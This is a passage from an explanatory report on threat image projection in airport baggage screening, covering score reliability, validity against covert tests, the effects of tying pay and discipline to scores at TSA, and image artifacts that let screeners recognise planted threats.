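Hofer and Schwaninger offer two explanations for the contrast. The cabin screeners had practised for several weeks on the standard image library later used in the study, and their catch rates were very high and hardly varied. The hold screeners had practised on images that were not in the study, and their library was harder. Experts had chosen 64 bombs and combined each with eight bags of varying difficulty. The hold system also showed complete stored images of bags, so each bomb image always had the same bag and position. In the cabin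 system, the same bomb might appear in an empty corner for one screener and under a tangle of cables for another, which adds luck to the score.

The two groups differed in too many ways for the study to show which explanation matters more. The later results at least show that a score based on threats inserted into real passengers' bags can be reliable if the images are hard enough and there are plenty of them.

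Hofer and Schwaninger also found large differences in how readily people flagged bags. Individual cabin screeners flagged between 0% and 19% of bags without a planted threat. Some of those flags were correct because the bag held a real prohibited item, but false alarm rates also varied widely in the hold system, where they were measured on inserted images of harmless bags. Buser (2023) explains in *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* that two people who are equally good at telling threats from harmless objects can have different catch rates because one is more willing to flag. If that willingness is a stable habit, it makes the catch rate more reliable, since the same people score highly month after month. High reliability may therefore partly reflect differences in caution rather than skill.

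### Covert tests as evidence of validity

To find out whether TIP scores are related to how well screeners detect real threats, Buser and colleagues compared the scores with the results of covert tests at the same airport. They used 1,184 tests in which a tester had put a real prohibited item in baggage, and left out tests with items hidden on the body. For each test, they averaged the screener's TIP results over the six months before and the six months after. They adjusted statistically for the type of item, the checkpoint, the X-ray machine and the difficulty of the test.

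Screeners found the item in 79% of the tests. The odds of finding it were about 1.46 times higher for each standard deviation by which a screener's TIP catch rate exceeded the average. If an average screener finds 79% of the items, one whose TIP catch rate is one standard deviation above average finds about 85%, and one whose rate is one standard deviation below finds about 72%. This difference matters for security because the weaker screener misses about 28% of the items, compared with about 15% for the stronger one.

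This is the best evidence available that a planted-item score can reflect real detection, but the study averaged 1,072 TIP events per screener, many more than most employers use. A score based on one month's items depends more on luck, so it must predict covert tests less well. The averages also included TIP results from after each test, so the study shows that the two measures are correlated, but not that a supervisor could have used the score to forecast who would fail. The study also did not vary what was at stake for the screeners, so it cannot show whether the correlation would hold if they were paid a bonus for high catch rates.

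Test difficulty mattered far more than the screener's TIP score. The odds of finding the item were about 88% lower in the hardest tests than in the easiest, and a screener's TIP score would have to be more than five standard deviations higher to offset that. If an airport compares two screeners' raw covert test results without accounting for difficulty, any difference will mostly reflect how hard their tests were.

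TIP catch rates were higher than the covert test result of 79%. Buser and colleagues warn that a screener with a TIP score of 90% should not be expected to find 90% of real threats, which are harder to detect on average. The covert test result doesn't exactly measure real detection either, because it depends on how well the testers hide things. TIP scores can help rank screeners, but they overstate the share of real threats each screener finds, so meeting an 80% pass mark doesn't guarantee that a screener would find 80% of real threats.

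An American study found weaker support. *Predicting Airport Screening Officers' Visual Search Competency With a Rapid Assessment* (Mitroff, Ericson and Sharpe, 2018) mainly examined whether a short tablet test could predict how well TSA officers work. Officers who did well on its 72 simulated bags were also faster and more accurate at the checkpoint. According to Buser and colleagues, Mitroff's team also compared TIP scores with covert tests, found a correlation of 0.31 in one data set and none in another, and concluded that the validity of TIP remained unclear.

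A low correlation is not surprising when each screener takes only a few covert tests. Suppose screeners' true chances of passing a covert test vary around 79% with a standard deviation of eight points, and each takes two or three tests, as at the European airport. Their pass rates would then have a reliability of only about 0.09, and even a perfect measure of ability would correlate with them at no more than about 0.3. The correlation of 0.31 is therefore compatible with a good score. A small sample could easily miss a real relationship, so finding no correlation doesn't establish whether the score is useful or useless. The European result deserves more weight because it uses many tests and adjusts for their difficulty, although it comes from a single airport.

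### A pass mark and a competent reviewer

Suppose an employer plants 20 items a month in a reviewer's work and requires her to catch 80% of them. Her true catch rate is 85%, so she is good enough. She passes if she catches at least 16 items and fails if she misses five or more. The probability that she fails is

P(5 or more misses out of 20) = 1 − Σ C(20, m) × 0.15^m × 0.85^(20−m), summed over m = 0 to 4,

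which is 17%. The probability that she fails at least once in twelve months is 1 − 0.83¹², or 89%.

The calculation assumes that her ability stays constant and that the employer draws each item independently at random from a large library. The items can differ in difficulty, as long as 85% is her average across the library. The next table shows the same calculation for other reviewers and for more items, with the pass mark still at 80%.

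| True catch rate | Fails on 20 items | Fails at least once in 12 months of 20 items | Fails on 100 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 59% | over 99% | 85% |
| 80% | 37% | over 99% | 44% |
| 85% | 17% | 89% | 7% |
| 90% | 4% | 41% | 0.1% |
| 95% | 0.3% | 3% | under 0.1% |

With 20 items, the below-standard reviewer, whose true catch rate is 75%, still passes 41% of the time. With 100 items, she passes 15% of the time, and the competent reviewer's risk of failing falls to about 7%.

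Much of the unfairness comes from judging the same person twelve times a year and acting on every failure. If the employer instead judged each reviewer once, on all 240 of the year's items, the reviewer at 85% would fail less than 2% of the time and the one at 75% would pass about 4% of the time. But a reviewer who became careless in January could then go on missing real errors until December. As a compromise, a supervisor can keep the monthly tests and count the failures instead of acting on each one. The competent reviewer can expect to fail about two months in twelve and the weak one about seven, so the supervisor can usually tell them apart long before the year is over.

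Luck can also make retraining look more effective than it is. Suppose the reviewer at 85% fails one month, her employer sends her on a course, and she passes the next month. She had an 83% chance of passing even if the course taught her nothing. To find out whether the course works, the employer needs to compare reviewers who failed and took the course with similar reviewers who failed but didn't take it.

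The problem is worse where planting items takes a lot of work, as in code review. A software team that plants two bugs a month in the code each reviewer checks would need more than four years to reach 100 items per reviewer, and by then the reviewer may have changed jobs. The team can estimate how well its reviewers perform as a group, but it has little basis for ranking them individually.

### What punishing bad luck does to effort

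The management thinker W. Edwards Deming used a demonstration to show how absurd it is to judge people on chance results. As Olsen describes it, blindfolded "workers" dip paddles into a bin of red and white beads, and the red beads count as defects. The workers cannot influence how many red beads they pick up. The Deming Institute's *Red Bead Experiment* includes among its lessons the fallacy of ranking people by such past performance.

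In a laboratory experiment with simple cash payments, Sloof and van Praag (2010), in *The effect of noise in a performance measure on work motivation*, paid people for their actual performance plus a random amount. Participants worked significantly harder when the random amount varied more. This contradicts expectancy theory, a psychological account of motivation, which predicts that people work less hard when their effort has less influence on the measured result. An earlier experiment by Sloof and van Praag had found no effect in either direction.

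A pass mark works differently from a payment for every unit of output, and the table above suggests how luck changes the incentive. A reviewer who improves from 75% to 80% reduces her risk of failing by 41 percentage points on a 100-item test, but by only 22 points on a 20-item test. For a reviewer who improves from 85% to 90%, the reduction is 7 points on 100 items and 13 points on 20. A noisier test therefore gives competent reviewers more reason to worry about their scores and struggling reviewers less reward for improving, which is the opposite of what an employer would want if the aim is to help those who are struggling.

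Random noise in measured results can also reduce goodwill. In a gift-exchange experiment, an employer offers a generous wage, hoping the worker will respond with extra effort. Rubin and Sheremeta (2016), in *Principal–Agent Settings with Random Shocks*, found that wages and effort were well above standard predictions, but that both fell when random shocks distorted the results of the worker's effort, even when the employer could see the shocks. In a field experiment with 208 shops, Delfgaauw, Dur and colleagues (2015), in *The Effects of Prize Spread and Noise in Elimination Tournaments*, found that changes in prize money had a larger effect in shops whose past performance had been stable.

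These experiments tested pay and prizes, not compulsory retraining or dismissal, so they are indirect evidence about discipline. Rubin and Sheremeta's result is probably the most relevant to airport screening, because a screener on a flat wage who inspects every bag carefully does so largely out of goodwill. If she has to retrain twice a year because of bad luck, she may reasonably conclude that careful work does not protect her and look for a more dependable way to raise her score.

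## Choosing what to attach to the score: training, certification, pay or discipline

An employer can respond to a low catch rate by assigning the reviewer an afternoon of extra practice, or by taking away her certificate, bonus or job. That choice affects how much an unlucky month harms her, and how much she gains by raising her score in some way other than careful search.

Much of the evidence comes from TSA, which has at various times tied training, certification, pay and discipline to tests of its screeners. As far as its public documents show, only the training depended on Threat Image Projection (TIP). TSA's experience therefore shows how staff and managers respond to high stakes, but not whether those stakes lead screeners to hunt for planted images.

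### Training and feedback

Retraining is meant to correct a weakness, and it does little harm when the score is wrong, because a competent screener who fails by chance loses only a few hours.

In one June, 501 of the 830 security officers at Orlando International Airport failed TIP, according to a TSA memorandum obtained by the Orlando Sentinel and reported in Fox News' *More than half of Orlando airport screeners let dangerous items pass security* (2015). A TSA spokesman called the result an anomaly and blamed an influx of inexperienced officers, scheduling changes and new threat images. He said the officers did better in July.

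If the new images caused many of the failures, TSA retrained people whose ability hadn't changed. The better result in July doesn't show that the training worked, because the officers had also had another month to get used to the images. Unnecessary retraining was a tolerable mistake, but if the rule had been to suspend officers who failed, the airport would have had to suspend 60% of its officers or ignore the rule.

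An employer can also give reviewers feedback without sending them on a course. Hettiachchi, Schaekermann and colleagues tested this on Mechanical Turk in *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021). Workers drew a box around every face in photographs from a set of 140, which had ten photographs for each number of faces from 1 to 14. Like reviewers, the workers didn't know how many things there were to find, and they did worse when there were more.

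In the main "visible gold" condition, about one task in five was a gold question. Workers could not tell which until they had submitted an answer. They then saw the correct boxes beside their own, along with how many faces they had missed, how many of their boxes matched no face, and how accurate each remaining box was. TIP gives similar but less detailed feedback when it reveals a planted threat.

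The researchers measured quality by how much each worker's box overlapped the correct one. They divided the area the two boxes shared by the total area the boxes covered together, and counted a missed face as zero. They had correct answers for all 140 photographs, so they could measure quality on all the work, not just the gold questions.

| Condition | Average overlap |
|---|---|
| Standard pay, no gold questions | 73.7% |
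| Pay in proportion to the number of faces | 69.1% |
| Low basic pay, plus a bonus for each further face labelled correctly | 59.5% |
| Visible gold, with a warning for poor work | 75.5% |
| Visible gold, with a bonus for good work | 74.7% |
| Improved visible gold, with a running score, bonuses and blocking | 79.3% |

Paying reviewers for real findings does not always remedy a distorted score. Workers in the third row earned money for every real face they found, and their work was the worst of the six conditions. Hettiachchi and colleagues attribute this mainly to the low guaranteed payment. Workers had to trust a stranger to pay the rest, and many seem to have decided it wasn't worth the effort.

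When workers got feedback from gold questions only at the start, their work deteriorated as they went on, much as it did without any gold questions. It stayed steady when gold questions continued throughout. A schedule that began with frequent gold questions and later dropped to one in twenty worked about as well as a constant one in five, and used 11 gold questions per 100 tasks instead of 20.

These gains are uncertain. Only 24 people worked in the condition without gold, and the statistical tests compared individual pieces of work, not workers, so a few unusually good or bad workers could account for a difference of two points. Many workers in the gold conditions also left after a few tasks. The researchers welcomed this as a sign that the checks put some people off, but it means the average could have risen even if nobody learned anything. An online platform can replace those workers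 within hours, but an airport can't easily replace screeners. The overlap measure also ignores boxes drawn where there is no face, so, like a catch rate, it doesn't count false alarms.

Every visible gold condition attached possible consequences to the score. Even in the mildest, workers read that they could lose access to future tasks if they did poorly, although the researchers didn't block anyone. The experiment supports prompt, detailed feedback, but it doesn't show how well it works when nothing depends on the score.

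### Certification

Certification keeps people who can't do the job from doing it. Some test of this kind is hard to avoid, and a separate test lets an employer give everyone images of similar difficulty.

In 2006 TSA introduced a pay system called the Performance Accountability and Standards System (PASS) and made it part of annual certification. TSA later listed this among its improvements, describing it as a move from a one-time pass or fail to coaching and cash incentives. But under the PASS directive, released in the same file as TSA's *Qualification Requirements* (2010), officers still needed a rating of at least "Achieves Standards" to be recertified, and needed recertification to keep their jobs, so the same rating could decide both an officer's raise and her employment.

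The American Federation of Government Employees, a union that represents airport screeners, reported in 2008 that many officers at the Detroit airport had failed a new version of the annual X-ray image test after training for it. According to the union, Kip Hawley, the head of the Transportation Security Administration, had already told staff in an email that the agency trained and tested them on different standards, and that those standards did not reflect how they did their jobs. The union also said that some airports lacked working practice software and that some trainers had given wrong information about what counted as a threat.

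Hawley's admission came from management, which doesn't share a union's interest in making a test look unfair. A screener who fails because she learned a different rule may still be able to see the object. More training on the test's images would raise her score but might not improve her work at the checkpoint.

Lowell Denny, a screener for six years, described the tests in Labor Notes' *Scrutinizing the Scrutinizers* (2013). He said there were three, that the process often took nearly half a year, and that screeners who failed any of them were dismissed. He considered the image test the least controversial, though he found it far harder than the practice software. He objected more to an ambiguous written quiz and to a practical exam in which the tester decided any dispute. He described months of anxiety and low morale, and thought colleagues were reluctant to join a union when they might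 lose their jobs at the next round of tests. This is a single account from someone campaigning against the tests.

TSA's own results provide some support for this. GAO found that the share of officers who passed the annual review on the first attempt was fairly constant from 2009 to 2015, except for a dip in 2010 and a rise of similar size in 2015. TSA officials attributed the dip to TSA staff taking over from a contractor as examiners and marking less flexibly. Before the rise, TSA had spread the tests over the year and allowed up to two practice runs before the scored attempt at a practical test, after officers complained that the testing caused needless anxiety and affected their performance. Both the dip and the rise could have happened without any change in how well screeners found weapons.

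### Pay

Performance pay is meant to make people do better than the minimum. TSA began with a two-category system inherited from the FAA, in which satisfactory work earned a bonus and unacceptable work did not. Route Fifty's *TSA performance bonuses are pass-fail* reported GAO's objection that two categories were too few to reward the best performers or deal with the worst. A later system, PASS, took effect on 1 April 2006 and had four ratings at first, then five.

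For ordinary screeners, the rating combined technical proficiency, broader competencies, readiness for duty, training and development, and extra assignments ("collateral" duties). TSA's directive doesn't mention TIP, but TSA set out the scoring on a separate card each year, so a TIP score might have counted. There is no public evidence that it did.

Government Executive's *TSA announces 2009 performance-based payouts* (2008) reported special bonuses of $600 to $1,500 for TSA officers with high scores on an image detection test and for high performers qualified to screen both passengers and checked baggage.

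The next table gives the ratings for 2007 and the resulting payments, from written testimony to a Senate subcommittee by TSA's deputy administrator, Rossides (2008). The last column shows the total of the raise and bonus for an officer earning $30,000, a salary within the range that a union leader gave for most of the officers her union represented. The total excludes the 3.5% increase that everyone received.

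| Rating | Share of staff | Payment | First-year value at $30,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role Model of Excellence | 15% | 3.5% raise and $2,000 | $3,050 |
| Exceeds Standards | 46% | 2% raise and $1,000 | $1,600 |
| Achieves Plus | 27% | 1% raise and $1,000 | $1,300 |
| Achieves Standards | 12% | $500 | $500 |
| Does Not Meet Standards | under 1% | None | $0 |

Moving up from the third TSA rating to the second was worth $300, and from the second to the first, $1,450. Two officers of almost equal merit could therefore receive very different sums if they fell on either side of the top boundary. TSA later switched to a score out of 100, but the union AFGE complained in *TSA Union Agency Pay Ratings Continue to Be Cause for Concern* that managers could move someone across a boundary by changing the score by a point or two. It also objected that TSA had raised the boundaries for 2009 without warning.

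Rossides cited the large improvement in ratings as evidence that PASS worked. In the first year, 2% of staff received the top rating and 20% the next, according to Government Executive's *TSA to modify screener pay system* (2007). A year later, 61% were in the top two. This rise is weak evidence of better work, because the ratings determined pay, TSA had added a rating level in the meantime, and the supervisors who gave the ratings were themselves rated on how well they ran PASS.

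In a spoken statement the same day, Rossides also cited long-serving staff and a survey in which 94% of officers called their work important. This evidence doesn't show whether screeners found more weapons, and neither of that day's statements cited covert test results. Low turnover can also occur without performance pay. TSA later adopted a pay plan that mirrors the ordinary federal scale, and TSA's *One year later* reported that officer attrition fell from 17.1% in 2022 to 12.5% in 2023.

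As more screeners received high ratings, each rating also paid less. According to AFGE's *TSA Employees Say Pay Raise Package Inequitable*, an "Exceeds Standards" rating brought a 3% raise and $2,000 in the first round, but 2% and $1,000 in the second. Government Executive's *Union calls for investigation into TSA turnover* (2008) reported a second union's complaint that TSA had spread the same money over more people. By TSA's figures the total did grow, but only by 13%, from $67.9 million to $76.8 million, while the share of staff in the top two ratings nearly tripled. When the budget is limited, bonuses for high scores make screeners compete with each other, which gives them less reason to help their colleagues.

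AFGE reported that by March 2008 Hawley himself was telling staff that PASS was too complicated and had "distracted the workforce from its primary mission". He dropped the written procedures test for that year and promised better image tests. This is a version of Holmstrom and Milgrom's problem, in which rewarded tasks crowd out the rest of the job, although much of the distraction here came from paperwork and test preparation. Managers also decided who got the extra assignments that could raise a screener's rating, and both unions alleged favouritism. Screeners could file a grievance about a rating, but no neutral third party would hear it.

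Labor Notes reported that the contract signed in 2012 separated testing from bonuses. TSA's *Transportation Officer Performance System*, a directive that cites the same contract, formally replaced PASS. In 2019 TSA returned to two ratings, similar to the arrangement GAO had criticised in 2003, and added a separate "Model Officer" programme of raises and awards for the best performers (TSA, 2019). In March 2025 the government announced that it was ending collective bargaining for screeners (TSA, 2025), which would remove the means by which they had won the separation of tests from bonuses.

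Research from before TIP doesn't settle whether money improves detection. In *Review of the Literature Related to Screening Airline Passenger Baggage*, Lofaro, Gibb and colleagues (1994) cite one report that reward systems had proved effective at many checkpoints. They also cite Earl Wiener, who argued in 1975 that even a substantial reward has little effect on inspection accuracy, because people can't perceive better just by wanting to. Both could be right, since money may persuade a bored screener to keep looking but won't help her recognise a bomb component she has never seen.

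### Discipline

Discipline aims to deter carelessness, and dismissal also removes people who don't improve. Both make sense only if the reviewer could have chosen to do better. TSA's managers had to make this judgment under PASS. For poor performance, TSA's directive generally prescribed remedial work or an improvement plan, usually lasting 30 to 90 days. It reserved discipline for officers unwilling to follow procedures or instructions, though continued poor performance could also lead to formal action.

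A miss on a planted item doesn't show why the screener missed it. A screener who was looking at her phone and one who studied the image but failed to recognise a dismantled pistol both get a miss. To discipline the first fairly, a manager needs evidence of what she was doing, such as a supervisor's observation or video of the checkpoint. Even covert tests, which use real objects, have this limit. In 2003, GAO reported that TSA regarded them as a "snapshot" of a screener's ability to detect threats at one moment, not as a measure of performance.

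When dismissal depends on a test, people with good records can lose their jobs. AFGE said officers with commendations were about to lose their jobs because they had failed the image test. Denny wrote in Labor Notes that TSA told dismissed officers they could reapply after several months, but without their seniority or previous pay. An airport that dismisses a good screener because of a bad test makes its checkpoint less safe, at least until it has trained a replacement.

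The only detailed fieldwork on how screeners react to TIP comes from Italy. For *Airport security contradictions*, Bassetti (2018) studied security staff at an international airport from April 2013 to March 2015, using field notes, interviews and video. One of her cases is a change in the technology and organisation of TIP. She found that having several organisations entangled with one another produced effects that nobody had foreseen or designed, and that these effects could escalate workers' resistance.

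Her finding suggests that an employer can't control how staff interpret a score just by stating its purpose. For example, a regulator might ask for TIP results to plan training, while a security company that fears losing its contract uses them to pressure individual screeners. The screeners will respond to that pressure, whatever the regulator intended.

*Can Radiologists Learn From Airport Baggage Screening?* describes a survey about inserting fictional patients into radiologists' normal work. Of the 153 who replied, 44% disagreed that it was a good idea and 31% agreed. Two-thirds listed fear of disciplinary action as a barrier, 72% listed fear of liability in court, and 40% listed unwanted ties to performance pay. Even more, 89%, raised a practical objection, time away from clinical work.

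The researchers also asked how the scores should be used. Nearly all respondents thought the radiologist should see the results, 57% would show them to a supervisor who was also a radiologist, and only 6% would show them to a supervisor who wasn't. For the most appropriate corrective action, 76% chose an acknowledgement on the spot and 7% chose a lesson followed by a test. These answers reflect radiologists' fears about a scheme they had not tried. The researchers surveyed 1,503 members of an association of academic radiologists and only a tenth replied, so the percentages may not represent the profession.

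### Changing the stakes while keeping the test the same

To learn how a consequence affects the way reviewers search, an employer would have to vary the consequence while giving everyone the same planted items. No study seems to have done this across the range from feedback to dismissal, in airports or elsewhere. TSA's history can't substitute for such a study because the agency changed its tests, examiners and pay rules too often, and sometimes at the same time.

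The closest evidence is a comparison within the visible gold experiment. Two groups met gold questions at the same rate. One read a warning that poor work could lose them future tasks, and the other could earn a bonus of 8 or 22 cents per image for staying above a set accuracy. Their average overlap was 75.5% and 74.7% respectively, and Hettiachchi and colleagues found no significant difference. But both groups faced mild consequences, and the comparison did not include a group that faced none. Their situation was also very different from that of a salaried screener who fears losing her job. The improved version did better than either, but it changed the schedule, the display and the consequences together, so it is unclear which change helped.

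An airport authority could run the missing experiment by giving all screeners the same image library and the same messages, paying a randomly chosen half a bonus for high catch rates, and comparing the two halves on covert tests that did not affect anyone's pay. If screeners without the bonus found 79% of the test items, as at the airport Buser and colleagues studied, the authority would need about 940 tests in each half to have an 80% chance of detecting a five-point difference. That airport recorded only about 1,200 tests in four years. TSA was running 6,500 a year when GAO examined it, so it could have gathered enough in under four months, or somewhat longer if it assigned whole checkpoints to one half or the other.

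Until somebody runs such an experiment, an employer with salaried reviewers has good reason to start with immediate feedback, and to order retraining only after several months of consistently low scores. The damage from tying jobs and bonuses to tests is better documented than any gain in detection. If a score stays low, a supervisor can watch the reviewer at work before deciding whether she needs training or discipline.

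The case for tying pay to the score is stronger where nobody can watch the reviewers work. A company that hires anonymous labellers online can't see whether they are looking at the images, and workers who expect to leave soon have little reason to care about training. Such a company can hardly avoid tying some pay or future work to gold questions, whose answers it already knows, but doing so also gives workers the strongest reason to learn to recognise those questions.

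## When reviewers learn what planted items look like

A reviewer can learn to recognise planted items just by seeing many of them, even if no one tells her which they are. Whether this also helps her find real errors depends largely on how closely the planted items resemble real ones.

### Whether practice carries over to real targets

Psychologists were studying planted signals before airports began to X-ray cabin bags. In 1964 Donald Broadbent noted that people had often suggested mixing artificial signals with real ones to help radar monitors and industrial inspectors. That year R. T. Wilkinson published an experiment on artificial signals as an aid to inspection. In many vigilance experiments, volunteers watched for rare signals over long periods and detected more when the experimenters added artificial ones.

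People can detect more signals just by becoming more willing to report them, so these results don't prove that anyone saw better. Cormier and Fobes (1996), in *Test and Evaluation Plan for Threat Image Projection with the CTX 5000*, described how the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) would test planted threats on a new scanner for checked baggage. They expected screeners who never saw a threat to forget how to examine a suspicious image properly. They also expected these screeners to become reluctant to flag bags, because nearly every flag would be a false alarm, probably with unpleasant consequences. Planted threats were meant to counter both problems.

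Cormier and Fobes also expected the practice to carry over well to real threats. They relied on the principle of identical elements, which holds that training helps with a job to the extent that the two share elements. In making this prediction, they assumed that planted threats would look identical to real ones.

Becker and colleagues have since tested what happens when planted targets and real ones differ. In their first experiment, 102 students looked for a letter T among shapes resembling the letter L. One ordinary screen in ten contained a T, and students got no feedback on the ordinary screens. In some blocks the researchers added 50 screens with known answers, either scattered among the ordinary ones or grouped in the middle, and showed students the right answer after each. Students then found more of the Ts on the ordinary screens. False alarms remained very rare, so the gain did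 not come from flagging more of everything.

In the second experiment, 160 students looked for either a T or an O. When every planted screen contained the same letter, students got better at finding that letter on ordinary screens but no better at finding the other one, even though they took longer before deciding that a screen had no target. When a letter appeared on 20% of the planted screens, students improved slightly at finding it, though the statistical evidence was borderline.

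Eye tracking in the third experiment suggested why. In that experiment, 32 students searched larger screens, and one letter appeared on 80% of the planted screens. The students' overall catch rate on ordinary screens rose from 68% without planted screens to 76% with them. They looked first at shapes resembling the letter planted most often, but they looked at no more shapes before giving up. In a fourth experiment, the benefit again appeared to come from making a target seem more common, not from feedback alone.

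Students searching for letters in a laboratory are doing a very different task from screeners searching for bombs. Planted items also probably don't have to match the real ones exactly. In an earlier experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and others, people searched for guns and knives, and planted examples helped even though they differed from the ones in the ordinary images. But planting may not help screeners at all with a kind of threat that is missing from their airport's image library.

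The mix of images may also affect what screeners look for. In the two libraries that Buser and colleagues described, bombs made up at least 60% of the images and knives between about 12% and 25%. If screeners respond as the students did, such a mix would lead them to look first for anything resembling a bomb. That may be a sensible priority, but whoever chooses the images should know that their choice may be setting it.

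The same habit could draw a screener's eyes to artifacts. If planted guns often lie at odd angles, she might start looking first at anything positioned that way. Becker and colleagues didn't test this, but it is a natural inference from their students' eye movements.

### What gives a planted threat away

Bassetti's fieldwork in Italy found that screeners recognised some planted images because they looked artificial. To learn how common this was, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, first interviewed nine screeners. Five of them said that the software sometimes put a threat in a position that made no sense. It could do this in two ways:

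- **Placement artifact:** the threat appears to pass through a solid object, such as a bomb that runs through the heel of a shoe.
- **Alignment artifact:** the threat lies at an angle that doesn't fit its surroundings, such as a bomb tilted at 45 degrees among neatly packed, horizontal items.

Only one or two screeners mentioned each of the other faults on the researchers' list, such as wrong colours, sizes or edges. Some of these complaints may have been mistaken, since a machine gun can look too big for a bag and still be the right size. All nine said that no cue outside the image, such as a noise from the computer or a short delay, gave the planted threats away.

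Four screeners had a different complaint, that some images had no visible fault but showed something no terrorist would do, such as laying a gun on top of a small purse. An unrealistic scenario makes the planted item easy to find, but it isn't quite an artifact because it doesn't prove that somebody planted the item. A passenger who forgot about a gun in her purse could produce the same image.

The researchers then asked 51 other screeners to rate 600 planted images from 14 X-ray machines at a European airport. The screeners first had an hour's introduction to the different kinds of artifact. At least 12 of them rated each image on seven-point scales, and the researchers counted a fault as present if the average rating rounded to five or more.

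| Fault | Share of planted images |
|---|---|
| Placement artifact | 17% |
| Alignment artifact | 15% |
| Either artifact | 24% |
| Unrealistic scenario | 26% |
| At least one fault | 34% |

Faults were much more common when the software put the threat among loose items in a tray, such as shoes, keys or a jacket, than when it put the threat inside a bag, suitcase or backpack. In trays, 65% of the images had at least one fault, compared with 8% in bags. More placements look plausible in a full bag, because the X-ray image often doesn't show which object lies above another. A bomb that overlaps a book in a crowded suitcase could be resting on it, whereas one that overlaps the only shoe in a tray may plainly be inside the heel.

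Screeners seem to see more artifacts when they look harder. When Riz à Porta and colleagues asked only whether an image looked artificial, raters indicated that 14% did. When the researchers went on to ask about placement and alignment, the figure rose to 24%. They suggest that the specific questions narrowed the raters' focus. A bonus for high catch rates might do the same by giving screeners a reason to look for signs of planting that they would otherwise overlook.

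These ratings could miss some artifacts. Screeners can only report what they consciously notice, and a faint difference might affect where they look without their knowing. They also rarely see a real bomb on the screen, so they may not know when a planted one has the wrong colour.

### How much the artifacts raise the score

An artifact doesn't affect the score if screeners notice it only after they have found the weapon. In *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025) measured the effect on detection by giving 83 professional screeners a simulated screening task with the 600 images from the rating study. Each screener inspected 600 images, a quarter of which contained a threat, and had to click on anything suspicious. At least 20 screeners judged each image, so the researchers could calculate a miss rate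 for every planted threat.

Artifacts are most common in trays and simple bags, where threats are easier to find anyway, so simply comparing the miss rates of images with and without artifacts would have made the artifacts look more helpful than they are. The researchers therefore used path analysis, a set of linked regressions that estimates the effect of each characteristic while holding others constant. The characteristics included how hard the threat was to recognise from its angle, how much of it other objects covered, and how cluttered and opaque the bag was.

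Alignment artifacts made threats easier to find. Screeners missed the threat about 3 percentage points less often for each extra point on the seven-point rating of poor alignment. Images with the artifact scored 2.17 points higher on that scale than images without it, so the artifact lowered the miss rate by about 6.5 percentage points (2.17 × 3). Placement artifacts had no detectable effect.

The researchers think the difference arises because people notice an object's orientation before they know what the object is, so a gun at an odd angle can attract the eye immediately. To notice that a bomb passes through a shoe, a screener must first see the bomb and the shoe as separate objects, and by then she has probably found the bomb.

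Just under one in six planted images had an alignment artifact, so the artifacts changed the airport's overall score only slightly. Without them, screeners would have missed 12.8% of the planted threats instead of 11.7%. The ordinary features that make a threat hard to see had an effect about five times as strong.

Riz à Porta and colleagues conclude that screeners mainly search for threats, not artifacts. They note that a screener who relied on alignment artifacts alone would catch only about one planted threat in six, whereas screeners at this airport caught 88%. This shows that the screeners weren't relying on artifacts alone, but they may still have followed the more tempting strategy of searching normally and also using artifacts to catch some threats they would otherwise miss.

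The 1.1-point average also understates how much an artifact can help when there is one. If screeners would otherwise miss about 13% of threats, a gain of 6.5 points means they miss misaligned threats only about half as often. The study measured this gain for images, averaging over all the screeners who saw them, so a few screeners could be relying heavily on artifacts while most ignore them.

Leaving out planted threats in trays and low-complexity bags lowered the catch rate by about 10 points, a far bigger change than leaving out those with alignment artifacts. The researchers argue that a terrorist would probably hide a weapon in a cluttered bag, so the airport's score overstates how often its screeners would find one.

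Easy hiding places and artifacts distort scores in different ways. If every screener gets the same mixture of easy and hard bags, the easy ones raise everybody's score, but a good screener still tends to beat a bad one. When there is an artifact, a screener can score well by looking at the wrong thing, and those who look for the artifact most benefit most.

The study has limits that matter to anyone who attaches consequences to the score. The data are correlational, so the estimates depend on the researchers being right about which characteristics affect which. The images came from one airport and from older X-ray machines that show a bag from a single angle. Most importantly, the researchers didn't vary the stakes. They asked screeners to inspect the images as they would at work, and no bonus or certificate depended on the result. In the cue-search model, the shortcut can be worthwhile with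 artifacts on only about one planted item in six, if it takes very little time. The study shows that artifacts had a small effect on the score under ordinary conditions, but it can't show how much larger the effect would be if screeners' pay depended on their scores.

### Seeing the same weapons again

Screeners can come to recognise a planted threat even if it looks perfectly realistic. Cormier and Fobes worried about this because the FAA had only a modest number of images. They planned to test whether three or four screeners in San Francisco could recognise an image the second time they saw it, and to space out the repeats accordingly.

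The figures from Buser and colleagues allow a rough estimate of how often repeats occur at a busy airport. The next table assumes that half of a screener's 345 planted images per half-year came from each of the two libraries (250 threat items, each shown from four angles). It also assumes that the software chose the images at random and that the airport replaced a random tenth of the items at the start of each year after the first.

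| Year | Planted images she has seen before | Planted items she has seen before, from any angle |
|---|---|---|
| First | 15% | 46% |
| Second | 38% | 82% |
| Third | 52% | 91% |
| Fourth | 61% | 92% |

From the second year onwards, a screener has already seen most of the guns and bombs that the software shows her, which may partly explain the rising catch rates at this airport. Replacing more than a tenth of the image library each year would reduce the number of repeats.

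A baggage screener who recognises a planted gun she has seen before isn't cheating. She still has to find it, because the software puts it in a different bag each time, and she would recognise the same model if a passenger carried it. But her score increasingly measures how well she knows the 250 planted items, and an attacker can choose something else.

Familiarity is more harmful in systems that show a complete stored image of a bag, because a screener may remember the bag and flag it without finding the bomb. Hofer and Schwaninger described an image library for hold baggage that partly prevents this by including each bag both with and without its bomb. A screener who recognised the bag would know that the image was a test, but not whether the bomb was there.

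### The message that nothing was planted

The system's messages can mislead screeners even if every planted image is perfect. Buser and colleagues repeat Schwaninger's 2009 warning about the message that appears after a screener flags a bag with no planted threat. A screener who only ever meets planted threats may take this message to mean that the bag is safe.

Her mistake is understandable, because every gun she has seen on the screen so far may have been fake. When the machine indicates that this one wasn't planted, the obvious conclusion is that she mistook a hairdryer for a gun.

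The invented screener from the start flagged 63 bags, of which 23 held planted threats, 3 held real prohibited items and 37 held nothing wrong. Before any message appears, the chance that a flagged bag holds a real item is 3 in 63, or about 5%. Once she knows that the software planted nothing, the chance rises to 3 in 40, or 7.5%, so the message should make her more careful about the passenger's bag. But the chance that she saw a prohibited item, planted or real, drops from 41% to 7.5%, which may be why the message feels like an all-clear.

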